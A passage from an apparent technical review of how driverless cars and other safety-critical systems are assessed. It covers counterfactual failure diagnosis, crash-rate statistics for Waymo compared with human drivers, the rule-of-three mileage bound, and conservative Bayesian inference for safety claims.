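| Curve | Crashes avoided, 100 simulations | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| Curve | Distance, 400 simulations | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| Straight | Crashes avoided, 100 simulations | 70% | 25% | 30% |
| Straight | Distance, 400 simulations | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Mixed | Crashes avoided, 100 simulations | 80% | 45% | 50% |
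| Mixed | Distance, 400 simulations | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.29 |

In a simpler simulator, random search and the new method both avoided every crash, but the new method did so with smaller changes. The two took about the same time, and DeCaF took longer.

DeCaF did slightly worse than random search at avoiding crashes here, though it had done much better in the tests by Ghazal and colleagues. One likely reason is that it had only 100 to 400 simulations in total here, whereas Ghazal and colleagues allowed up to 300 to find each example it learned from. They also designed it for signals that change over time, such as a throttle, and not for obstacle positions. The comparison is good evidence that necessary explanations help when simulations are scarce, but weaker evidence about which method is better in general.

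### The least change to a policy

Sometimes the aim is to change the agent's behaviour instead of its surroundings. In *Counterfactual Strategies for Markov Decision Processes*, Kobialka, Gerlach and colleagues (2025) start with a policy that leads to a bad outcome too often and look for the closest policy that keeps the risk under a chosen limit. They measure the distance between policies by adding the number of states where the decision changes, the average change over all states, and the largest change in any one state.

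In one example, an impatient customer applying for a bank loan ends up without one 41.1% of the time, above the limit of 20%. When the bank asks the customer to rework the application, the customer gives up 70% of the time and resubmits it 30% of the time. Changing these figures to 14% and 86% is enough to meet the limit, with every other decision unchanged. This shifts 0.56 of the probability in one state. Any policy that meets the limit must shift at least 0.51 in some state, so spreading the change over more decisions would reduce the largest shift only slightly.

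Despite the name, a counterfactual strategy is a forecast of future runs, so it doesn't need a noise assumption like the Gumbel-max model's. It does require correct transition probabilities and surroundings that don't respond to the new policy. An engineer could use it to ask how little a delivery robot's policy must change for the robot to get stuck on fewer than 1% of its trips.

The computation took about a second on average for models built from real loan records, but it was much harder for large models of Spotify listening sessions. For the six largest, every attempt with a limit between 0.17 and 0.33 ran out of time. In other cases the program proved that no policy could meet the limit. That result is also useful, because it shows that engineers have to change something other than the policy, such as the equipment or the operating domain.

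### How close an ordinary drive came to a crash

Engineers can apply the same idea to drives in which nothing went wrong. Zanardi, Censi and colleagues (2023), in *A Counterfactual Safety Margin Perspective on the Scoring of Autonomous Vehicles' Riskiness*, replay ordinary drives with other road users behaving badly. They might react late, look away from the road, fail to notice the car until it is close, or ignore a stop sign. Each kind of misbehaviour has an intensity λ, such as the number of seconds for which a driver looks away. The counterfactual safety margin is

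λ* = the smallest λ for which P(collision) > ε

where ε is a small probability that screens out flukes. For example, two robotaxis stop at the same light, one braking sharply and the other gently. Neither is hit. In the replays, the driver behind hits the first after looking away for 0.8 seconds and the second only after 2 seconds. The second robotaxi has the larger margin, although both have the same clean record.

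A regulator or insurer can estimate the margin without access to the car's software. A replay in which the car follows its recorded path gives a lower bound, and one in which it makes the best possible response gives an upper bound. Zanardi and colleagues found that deliberately making a driving policy worse reduced its margin, as it should. Higher speeds had no clear effect on the margin but made the simulated collisions more severe.

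Calculating a crash rate from the margin requires knowing how often people misbehave that badly. If one driver in 1,000 looks away for at least 0.8 seconds at such a moment, and one in 50,000 for at least 2 seconds, the first robotaxi is 50 times as likely to be hit. But if nearly everyone who looks away does so for 3 seconds, the two risks are almost the same.

*Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) uses a related measure for cars that follow one another. It finds that 14.7% of the recorded moments would have led to a collision if the car in front had braked and the follower had maintained its acceleration until it reacted. Among the moments when the follower was no faster than the car in front, 7.6% would have led to a collision, even though time to collision, a common warning measure, is infinite in such cases. These figures also don't account for how often the car in front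 actually brakes.

### What engineers can do with a diagnosis

A sufficient explanation is a good source of new tests. Engineers keep obstacles 3, 5 and 6, vary everything else, and collect more crashes of the same type. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (2026) points out that this is especially useful when failures are rare and hard to produce in simulation.

A diagnosis can also suggest a repair, but engineers need to retest the repaired system. In *Enhancing RL Safety with Counterfactual LLM Reasoning*, Gross and Spieker (2024) studied a simulated cleaning robot that had a 60.3% chance of running out of energy. They found the states in which its next action could lead directly to that failure and replaced that action with the robot's second choice. This raised the chance to 66.0%, whereas replacements suggested by a language model lowered it to 40.6%.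 Both sets of changes targeted the same failure, and the researchers had to recalculate the risk to see which one helped.

DeCaF turns its successful changes into a rule that engineers could adopt as a requirement, for instance that the throttle stay below a certain value in the first seven seconds. When Ghazal and colleagues generated new inputs that obeyed such rules, only 71% of them passed, even with DeCaF's most successful version, so each rule is a hypothesis that needs its own tests. A rule may also concern something engineers can't control. One rule for a simulated cruise control requires that the car in front not slow down by more than 0.5 m/s² in the first five seconds. Other drivers will not obey that rule, so it mainly shows that the controller needs work.

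A diagnosis doesn't measure how often a system fails. In the DeCaF experiments, 402 of 670 tests failed, but only because the program was searching for failures. Finding one cause also doesn't rule out others. The search by Yaacov and colleagues stops at the first necessary explanation it confirms, and a controller that learns to handle obstacles 1 and 3 may still crash because of something else.

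### Driving models that question their own plans

Some driving models now plan using what their developers call counterfactual reasoning. *Counterfactual VLA* (Peng, Ding and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that takes in video and writes a short plan for the next 6.4 seconds, such as accelerating and keeping its lane. In difficult scenes, it also writes what would happen if it followed the plan, then revises the plan before choosing a path. It reduced path error by up to 17.6% and collisions with recorded traffic by 20.5% compared with a model that only outputs a path.

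Most of this improvement did not depend on the written reasoning. The error, measured for the best of six predicted paths, was 0.93 for the simpler model and 0.77 for the new one. The new model's error was 0.79 with its reasoning switched off, and 0.93 when Peng and colleagues forced it to reason in every scene.

In *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, Oh and Lee (2026) trained five small open vision-language models on accident videos, with and without counterfactual reasoning before each decision. The reasoning mostly made the models more cautious. In videos of normal driving, one model wrongly chose to stop or slow down 69% of the time with the reasoning and 25% without it.

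Oh and Lee then masked objects in the videos. If a model had identified what caused an accident, hiding the cause should have changed its decision more often than hiding something irrelevant. People responded this way, but most of the models did not. The same model, trained with the reasoning, changed its decision in 52% of cases when the cause was hidden, 55% when an irrelevant object was, and 52% when part of the background was. These were small general-purpose models, so the result may not hold for a specialised system like the one Peng and colleagues built.

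A model may therefore drive better after learning to write such reasoning, but the text is not evidence that it drives safely. If a car reports that it slowed down for a pedestrian, an assessor can remove the pedestrian in simulation and see whether the car still slows down. *ExceptionDrive* (2026) does the reverse, adding hazards to a scene to see how a planner's path changes. A large change shows only that the planner reacted, possibly by swerving towards the hazard or into something else. The benchmark's main score therefore measures whether the new path keeps the required distance from the hazard.

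## How much failure-free operation proves

The direct way to measure how often a system fails is to operate it and count the failures. This works well for common events such as dented bumpers but badly for rare ones such as deaths.

### The rule of three

Suppose a fleet drives n miles without a failure, and each mile carries the same small probability F of one. The chance of getting through a single mile is 1 − F, so the chance of getting through all n is

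(1 − F)^n ≈ e^(−nF)

The chance of a clean record falls to 5% when nF is ln 20, or about 3. A fleet with a failure rate above 3/n would have less than a 5% chance of such a record, so statisticians can reject rates above 3/n at 95% confidence. After 3 million clean miles, for instance, they can reject any rate above one per million miles. The probability that the rate is lower need not be 95%, because it also depends on how plausible a lower rate was before the first mile.

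In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this to American roads, where 1.09 people died per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives a requirement of about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the same cars could show that they match the human injury rate with two months of injury-free driving.

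Those figures assume a perfect record. If one person dies, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7, and the fleet needs 435 million miles. Even a fleet with a fifth of the American death rate may need the extra miles, because it has only a 55% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. Small improvements over human drivers take far longer to show. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet 20% safer would need 11 billion miles, or about 500 years with their hundred cars, for an 80% chance of demonstrating the improvement.

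Software engineers knew of this problem long before driverless cars. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini, and separately Butler and Finelli, argued that testing could not demonstrate the failure rates that aviation demands. For testers to reject a failure rate above one in a billion flight hours, a single aircraft would have to fly for about 340,000 years without a failure. Littlewood and Strigini also showed that a clean record predicts little by itself. Someone who starts with no idea of the failure rate and then sees n hours without a failure should expect only about an even chance of another n failure-free hours. In *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs*, a later talk on driverless cars, Strigini calls RAND's result "not news" and concludes that developers also have to use what they knew before the driving began.

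### How far real fleets have come

Waymo has now driven almost as far as RAND's calculation required. Its safety page reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The page compares the crashes on those miles with the number human drivers would have had. The counts in this table are calculated from the page's differences and percentages.

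| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |

Luck cannot explain differences this large. But the count of serious crashes may rise, because Waymo needs a police report to classify a crash as serious and marks it "unknown" until one arrives. The count was also 3 on an earlier version of Waymo's page, which covered 170.7 million miles to December 2025. At that rate we would expect fewer than two more in the next 100 million miles, so finding none is not surprising, but late reports could be part of the reason.

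Waymo's researchers have published peer-reviewed studies that use the method. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises the first, which covered 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes. The second covered 56.7 million miles and 11 types of crash. According to Waymo, it found 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections, 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and 82% fewer that injured cyclists or motorcyclists. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that the second study also found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries.

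The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, made its own count. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, started with 1,692 reports that companies had filed with the federal regulator, NHTSA, from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then dropped incidents that happened off public roads, happened with a human driving, or were not really crashes, such as a parking gate's arm coming down on a car. For each of the remaining 736, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on it. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159.

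Driverless Waymo cars, which had covered 50 million miles, were involved in 64 of those crashes. Their rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles was 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%) than the 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers in the same urban areas. Their injury crash rate was 81% lower.

Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 3% higher in Austin. The Austin figure is based on two crashes in 555,000 miles, which is consistent with a true rate from 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles. Waymo's overall rate was still lower than the human rate after adjusting for the mix of cities. The adjustment matters because more than half of Waymo's miles were in Phoenix, where human drivers had the highest crash rate. Applying each city's human rate to Waymo's miles in that city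 gives 192 expected crashes. Waymo had 64, which is 67% fewer.

Arizona's lower police-reporting threshold for property damage ($300, compared with $1,000 in California and Texas) also adds minor crashes to the human total in Phoenix. But Waymo's rate of injury crashes there, which the threshold should not affect, was also 81% lower than the human rate.

### The same miles with people driving

The 1,024 injury crashes in the table are a counterfactual estimate of how many would have happened if people had driven the same miles. A human benchmark like this matches mainly the city and the type of road, while a crash replay matches far more of the driving.

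Small choices in that matching can greatly change the answer. The next table gives injury crashes per million miles. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so the third column corrects the IIHS human rate to account for them. Waymo's benchmark already includes this correction.

| City | Human rate, IIHS | Human rate, IIHS, with unreported crashes | Human rate, Waymo's benchmark | Waymo's cars |
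|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.96 | 1.95 | 0.56 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.54 | 2.49 | 0.86 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 2.09 | 3.25 | 0.52 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 1.87 | 6.71 | 0.67 |

The corrected IIHS rate and Waymo's benchmark are nearly equal in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but they differ by a factor of 3.6 in San Francisco. The IIHS figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. Crashes are more frequent per mile on dense city streets, so this weighting should raise the benchmark, but Waymo's 90% reduction in San Francisco depends heavily on the size of that increase.

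Compared with the uncorrected IIHS rates, without either adjustment, Waymo's cars have about half as many injury crashes as human drivers across the four cities, and 47% fewer in San Francisco. This comparison is biased against Waymo because it counts every alleged injury after a Waymo crash but only the human crashes reported to the police. The mileage therefore supports the claim that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers where they operate. The size of the reduction is less certain, and driving more miles will not remove that uncertainty.

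Time of day is harder to match, because the public mileage data are annual averages. About 41% of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. If that is because Waymo does more of its driving late at night, when human crash rates are higher, both benchmarks are too low and understate its advantage. Differences in speed may overstate it. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, and Teoh and colleagues could exclude freeways from the human data but not fast suburban roads.

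Waymo's cars are also newer than most. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an insurance study covering 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than human drivers of recent models. Vehicle age therefore explains little of the difference.

Waymo's cars drive many of their miles with nobody on board. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 cars were empty when they crashed, so there were fewer people to hurt. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and airbag crashes fell as much as injury crashes did. That answers the statistical objection well. Empty trips still add traffic, but at 18% of the human injury-crash rate, Waymo's cars would have to drive more than five times the miles they replace before injury crashes increased.

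Finally, the benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo says it cannot calculate a crash rate for attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles people drive while attentive. Reference drivers allow a comparison with attentive driving only in individual conflicts.

### Which crashes count

Until June 2025, companies had to report almost any contact to NHTSA, whereas human drivers leave many crashes unreported. The 736 incidents in the IIHS study included 372 with driverless Waymo cars, or 7.4 per million miles. A direct comparison with the human rate of 4.06 would suggest that Waymo crashed 83% more often. The IIHS conclusion depends on the researchers' judgment that only 64 of the 372 were serious enough to report, which they acknowledge was subjective. But about 200 would have had to qualify for Waymo's rate to match that of human drivers.

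Hughes (2026) fairly complains in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* that data on driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. The problem is smaller for serious outcomes, since people rarely fail to report a crash in which an airbag deploys. According to its release notes, Waymo refocused its page on these outcomes in June 2025.

Crash rates must also be compared in the same units. In 2022, Americans had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but those crashes involved 3.3 vehicles per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Waymo counts each of its cars that crashes, so the second figure is the right comparison. Using the first would make its cars look about 1.7 times as bad relative to human drivers.

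None of these rates accounts for fault. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 driverless Waymo crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that caused an injury or deployed an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. The review found only one case, the Santa Monica collision, in which a moving Waymo hit someone and could plausibly have been at fault. Most of the other possible mistakes by Waymos involved stopping in a bad place or for too long.

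Removing the crashes that other people caused from Waymo's record but leaving them in the human one would make the comparison unfair. A car can also contribute to being hit from behind, for example by braking for no reason. Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than they did human-driven ones, though the confidence interval barely includes no difference.

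Waymo's benchmark comparison leaves out crashes that its cars contribute to without any contact. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo car onto a freeway it was not qualified to use, and it stopped in a lane near an entrance ramp. An SUV swerved around it and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. The comparison would exclude this crash because nothing touched the Waymo. Waymo excludes such cases to be consistent with police data, which omit vehicles that nobody hit. But if driverless cars stop in dangerous places more often than people do, the comparison will miss the resulting crashes.

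### What the mileage says about deaths

Waymo's 271.3 million miles are close to RAND's 275 million, but the record is not free of deaths. Understanding AI describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a turning Waymo, landed in the path of another car and died. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that a car in Dallas hit a man in August 2026 and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, and he died. The Dallas crash falls outside the period and the cities that Waymo's page covers. Neither account suggests that the Waymo caused the death, but such crashes count under a benchmark that ignores fault.

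RAND's rate is also in the wrong units here, because it counts deaths rather than vehicles in fatal crashes. In the IIHS data, about 2.2 human-driven vehicles per 100 million miles were involved in a fatal crash. If Waymo's cars had been in one fatal crash over 271.3 million miles, the 95% upper bound on their rate would be 1.7 per 100 million miles, which is below the human rate, but a second crash would raise it to 2.3, which is above. Waymo does not separate deaths from serious injuries on its page, and it says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths.

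If Waymo's true death rate were half the human one, it would need about 880 million miles for an 80% chance of showing that its rate was lower. At the pace of early 2026, it would reach that total in about three more years. For now, the case that Waymo's cars prevent deaths rests on the large fall in serious crashes and on replays of fatal ones. Both are relevant evidence, but they support that conclusion only if we assume that deaths fall in line with these results.

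### What an average leaves out

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Koopman (2025) argues that net failure rates are not enough, because people also care about negligent driving and who bears the risk. Total injuries could fall from 100 to 40 while injuries to cyclists rose from 5 to 15, and cyclists would have good reason to object.

Waymo's figures do not show such a transfer. Injury crashes fell by 93% for pedestrians, 86% for cyclists and 82% for motorcyclists. The IIHS study found that the rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher than for human drivers, but that estimate is based on only three crashes, and its interval runs from 62% lower to almost four times as high.

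The objection about negligent driving is harder to answer with crash rates. Strigini notes that software faults tend to cause failure with high probability in specific situations. A car might do the wrong thing nearly every time it meets one rare road layout and still have an excellent average crash rate. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) reports a Waymo recall after several cars drove past ramp closures into construction sites. A regulator can reasonably require a repair for such a fault without waiting to see whether the fault raises the injury rate.

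The results also apply only to the company and roads they came from. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) observe that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. Other American operators publish little or no mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates, as IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage. This can show that one type makes up an unusually large share of a company's crashes, but not whether its cars crash more often.

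### What the bound takes for granted

The 3/n bound assumes that every mile carries the same risk. If the risk varies, the bound applies to the average over the miles the fleet actually drove. Suppose a fleet drives 100 million miles without a failure, 1 million of them on ice. The overall bound is 3 failures per 100 million miles, but the bound for ice alone is 3 per million, which is 100 times higher. A developer who used the overall figure to justify a winter service in Minneapolis would be relying on 99 million miles that provide little evidence about safety on ice.

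It also assumes that failures on different miles are independent. Cars in one fleet share software, maps and a network connection, so they can fail together. Understanding AI reports that in April 2026 the Chinese robotaxi service Apollo Go appeared to shut down suddenly, leaving cars stopped across Wuhan, some on freeways. This seems to have caused several crashes.

To see the effect on the bound, suppose a fleet has a 1 in 1,000 chance each day of having 50 crashes, and otherwise has none. It averages one crash every 20 days. If crashes were independent, 300 days without one would be almost impossible. Because they all happen together, the fleet has a 74% chance of going 300 days without one. For failures like this, the number of days observed matters more than the number of miles driven, and adding cars to the fleet increases only the miles.

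The last assumption is that neither the system nor its surroundings change, which Strigini calls a stationary world. Surroundings change slowly, as pedestrians learn how robotaxis behave and more of the traffic becomes driverless. The human benchmark also changes. The American traffic death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, partly because cars became safer. The system changes every time the developer updates its software.

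### After an update

Strictly, the evidence for the bound starts again from zero with every update, because the new version has not driven yet. Strigini says it "seems crazy" to treat years of safe operation as proving nothing, and asks how much they do prove.

If the developer can show that the new version fails at most k times as often as the old one, then n failure-free miles with the old version bound the new version's failure rate at 3k/n. If the update at most doubles the risk, for example, each old mile counts as half a mile. The developer can't get k from the driving record and needs another source, such as an analysis of what changed or replays of old conflicts with the new software. If there is a 10% chance that the update introduced a serious fault of unknown frequency, no number of miles with the old version can raise confidence in the new one above 90%.

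A developer also can't exclude crashes from the record while keeping the crash-free miles before them, since that would give every fleet a perfect record. If it restarts the record after each crash, on the grounds that an update has fixed the cause, it must discard those miles too.

Waymo combines data from all its software versions. It notes that researchers studying automatic emergency braking do the same, and also combine manufacturers, and it says that it assesses each new version separately before release. The combined crash rates have been fairly steady. Waymo's cars had 0.71 injury crashes per million miles up to December 2025, and about 0.61 over the roughly 100 million miles added since then. The rate of crashes with an airbag deployment went from 0.28 to 0.32. Chance could explain both changes.

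This is evidence more about the process that produces the updates than about any one of them. We can roughly estimate how strong the evidence is with the same formula, counting updates instead of miles. If a developer has released 30 updates and none made the cars seriously more dangerous, we still can't rule out a chance of up to about 10% that the next one will. Even that conclusion requires enough driving after each update to have noticed an increase in danger, and it assumes that the next update resembles the earlier ones, which may not be true if it adds a new sensor or a completely retrained planning network.

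### A new city

City launches provide even less repetition than updates. Five successes in five launches are only enough to reject a failure chance above 45% for the sixth. Waymo's five cities also have little or no snow, so their record is weaker evidence about Minneapolis than about San Diego.

Insurers' standard method for this problem is credibility weighting, which *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* applies to driverless cars in new operating domains. The insurer averages the local record with the record from elsewhere and gives the local record more weight as it grows. In the IIHS data, Austin had 3.6 crashes per million miles and the other three cities together had 1.26. If Austin's short record gets a weight of 10%, the estimate for Austin is 1.49. The weight is a judgment about how much cities differ, and the method fails if the new city differs in a way that the earlier cities never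 did.

Discounting the early Austin figure would have been sensible. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin, and its injury-crash rate there is now the lowest of its five cities.

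## Adding prior knowledge without optimism

The 3/n bound leaves out everything engineers knew before the driving started. By then a developer has usually tested the car in simulation and checked its emergency braking, and an assessor may have good reason to think it safe. Bayesian inference can combine this knowledge with the miles driven, but the standard method needs a complete prior that gives a probability for every possible failure rate, and nobody has evidence that detailed.

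### What a convenient curve assumes

Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a delivery robot fails less than once per 10,000 miles. To get a complete prior, the assessor fits an exponential distribution to that figure, because this distribution keeps the calculations easy. Under it, the probability that the failure rate exceeds a limit falls tenfold each time the limit rises by one failure per 10,000 miles. So before any testing, the assessor is also 99% confident that the robot fails less than twice per 10,000 miles, and 99.9% confident that it fails less than three times. Those two extra figures follow from the choice of distribution, and no evidence supports them.

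This does little harm when there are many failures to count, because the data soon outweigh the prior. With few failures or none, the shape of the curve can determine the result. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) avoids the problem with conservative Bayesian inference (CBI). The assessor states only the part of the prior they can defend, here the 90%, and then calculates the result using the least favourable complete prior consistent with that part.

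### The worst prior

Let ε be the developer's target for the failure rate, θ the prior confidence that the system meets it, and p a less demanding limit that the assessor wants to claim. One of the theorems proved by Zhao and colleagues covers this case. After n miles without a failure, the confidence that the rate is no higher than p is at least

θe^(−nε) / [θe^(−nε) + (1 − θ)e^(−np)]

The worst prior puts all its probability on two failure rates. It puts probability θ on a rate of exactly ε, because among systems that meet the target, those at ε are the least likely to produce a clean record. It puts the rest on a rate just above p, which is barely high enough to make the claim false and so takes a lot of driving to expose. It puts none between ε and p, because a system there would make the claim true.

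The same result is simpler in odds:

posterior odds = θ / (1 − θ) × e^(n(p − ε))

The assessor starts out 90% confident that the delivery robot fails less than twice per 10,000 miles. Raising that confidence to 99% takes about 24,000 miles without a failure. With the exponential curve, the assessor had 99% confidence without any of those miles.

### Miles with and without prior confidence

Zhao and colleagues applied the theorem to the American death rate that RAND used, 1.09 per 100 million miles. They supposed that a company aims to build a car with a death rate 100 times lower, and asked how far the car must drive to show, with 95% confidence, that it is at least as safe as human drivers. The figures of 69 and 476 million miles in this table come from their paper, and the other CBI figures follow from their theorem.

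| Prior confidence that the car is 100 times safer | Miles needed with no deaths | Miles needed with one death |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 69 million | 1.56 billion |
| 50% | 273 million | 1.76 billion |
| 10% | 476 million | 1.96 billion |
| None stated (RAND's method) | 275 million | 435 million |

Strong prior confidence cuts the clean miles needed to 69 million, a quarter of RAND's figure. But most of the final confidence comes from the prior, since those miles only raise confidence from 90% to 95%, and an assessor who started at 95% would not need any.

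No number of clean miles can justify claiming a rate below the target ε, because the worst prior gives no probability to such rates. Even to show a rate no more than 10% above the target, the company would need about 69 billion clean miles, compared with 25 billion under RAND's method.

The method is more practical for modest targets. Suppose a developer is 90% confident that a farm vehicle fails less than once in 10,000 miles, and wants to be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 miles. About 830 miles without a failure are enough, compared with 3,000 under the rule of three.

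### After a failure

A single death raises the required distance from 69 million miles to 1.56 billion, nearly six times as far as Waymo's driverless cars had gone by June 2026, because the worst prior changes with the data. If nobody has died, the worst prior is one in which a good car barely meets its target. After a death, it is one in which a good car is nearly perfect. Such a car would almost certainly not have killed anyone yet, so the death looks like very strong evidence that the car is not a good one.

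The assessor can pick the worst prior after seeing the data because it does not represent anyone's belief. The assessor has some complete prior in mind, or could be brought to have one, and the calculation gives a figure that holds whichever prior that is.

The assessor must also state a floor, which is the lowest fatality rate the car could have. Zhao and colleagues set it at one death per 10^15 miles, on the grounds that tyres and engines sometimes fail even if the software never does. If the assessor could defend a floor of one death per 10 billion miles, the mileage required after a death would fall from 1.56 billion to about 500 million. Most of the mileage that a death adds to the requirement therefore comes from the choice of floor, which has no effect on the calculation for a clean record.

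Even when deaths accumulate, CBI requires far more miles than a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate as equally likely. With 43 deaths, showing a fatality rate 20% below the human rate takes 79 billion miles under CBI and 6.4 billion under the uniform prior.

### Other questions have other worst priors

British engineers used an informal version of this reasoning in the early 1990s, when they assessed the software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in an emergency. Experts could not agree that the software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands (occasions when it has to act). Some argued that they were confident enough of that figure to treat a failure rate below one in 1,000 as certain.

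Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, worked out when this is justified. Before any testing, it takes 99.91% confidence in the stronger figure, because in the worst case all the remaining doubt concerns software that fails every time. Someone who is 99% confident that software fails less than once in 2,000 demands must allow for an overall failure probability of about one in 95 before testing, but only about one in 1,750 after 50 demands without a failure. Software that always fails would have been exposed by then, so the worst remaining possibility is software that fails about once in 50 demands.

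This differs from the worst prior for the human death rate, where the bad systems sit just above the limit p, because that prior was used to judge how confident to be in a limit and this one is used to judge how likely the next failure is. Zhao and colleagues show that someone who reuses the worst prior for one question on the other can get an optimistic answer while believing it is cautious.

### A new city or a new version

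An assessor can also use CBI to estimate roughly how much a driving record from one city counts as evidence of safety in another. Suppose a company has driven the 69 million clean miles in city A, and the assessor has some confidence that the car is no more dangerous in city B. If that confidence is 100%, the company needs no further driving. If it is 99%, the company needs 19 million clean miles in B. At 80%, it needs more than 170 million, over twice what it needed in A with no earlier record.

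The assessor's 90% confidence in the target applied only to city A, which explains the apparent paradox. In the worst case, the 10% doubt about A and the 20% doubt about the comparison add up, leaving 70% confidence in B at the start. Driving in A does not reduce the doubt about the comparison, because the car might be nearly perfect in A and slightly too dangerous in B. The 69 million miles raise confidence in B only from 70% to 74%, and no amount of further driving in A could take it past 78%. The same calculation applies to a software update, with the old and new versions in place of the two cities. An assessor with direct grounds for 90% confidence in B would do much better to use those.

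### Where prior confidence comes from

The method protects an assessor from the unstated parts of a prior but not from a bad estimate of the stated part. Zhao and colleagues suggest starting with similar systems that passed similar checks in the past and finding what fraction turned out to be free of safety faults. They expect the strongest support to come from simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional methods. They also say more research is needed on how to justify beliefs strong enough for driverless cars.

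That is a serious gap, because 90% confidence that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers is a very strong belief to hold before the car has driven on a public road. Even Waymo's cars have about a twentieth, rather than a hundredth, of the serious crashes expected of human drivers. Careful development does not guarantee safety. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, recall that early Space Shuttle software had a one in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and that the first Ariane 5 control system was certain to destroy its rocket.

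Another possible source of prior knowledge is the falling rate of disengagements, the occasions when a safety driver takes over from the software. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) fitted eight forecasting models to 528 Waymo disengagements over 51 months. Their best estimate gave an even chance that the next one would come within about 7,000 to 8,000 miles. Such forecasts help a company plan its tests but are poor evidence of safety. As the software improves, safety drivers may trust it more and miss dangers they would once have caught. And if the latest update makes the software worse, the forecast won't reflect that until failures occur.

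### One safe period at a time

A regulator deciding whether to allow another year of operation needs to know the probability of getting through that year without an accident, and often doesn't need the lifetime failure rate yet. Bishop and colleagues use this short-term probability to justify what they call bootstrapping, in which each safe period of operation supports a limited further one.

Their simplest version starts with a prior probability that the system will never fail through a fault in its design. Suppose this is 0.9, and the assessor says nothing about how often the system fails if it is one of the fallible ones. Let x be the chance that a fallible system survives n miles. A system then survives n miles with probability 0.9 + 0.1x, and 2n miles with probability 0.9 + 0.1x². If it has already survived n, its chance of surviving n more is

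(0.9 + 0.1x²) / (0.9 + 0.1x)

This equals 1 when x is 0, because a system that bad would already have failed, and also when x is 1, because even a fallible system would then survive. Its lowest value is 97.4%, at x = √90 − 9, or about 0.487. So whatever the fallible systems are like, n safe miles raise the assessor's minimum confidence that the next n will be safe from 90% to 97.4%.

The figure is the same whether n is a thousand miles or a million. Longer periods get less support:

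| Further miles, after n safe ones | Chance of no failure, at least |
|---|---|
| n | 97.4% |
| 2n | 96.0% |
| 5n | 94.0% |
| 10n | 92.7% |
| 100n | 90.5% |

A company could drive 1,000 miles, then another 1,000, then 2,000, then 4,000, with at most a 2.6% risk of failure at each step after the first. These risks do not add up without limit, because under this prior the chance of ever failing is at most 10%. A different kind of fallible system reaches the 2.6% limit at each step, so no single car can carry that much risk at every step.

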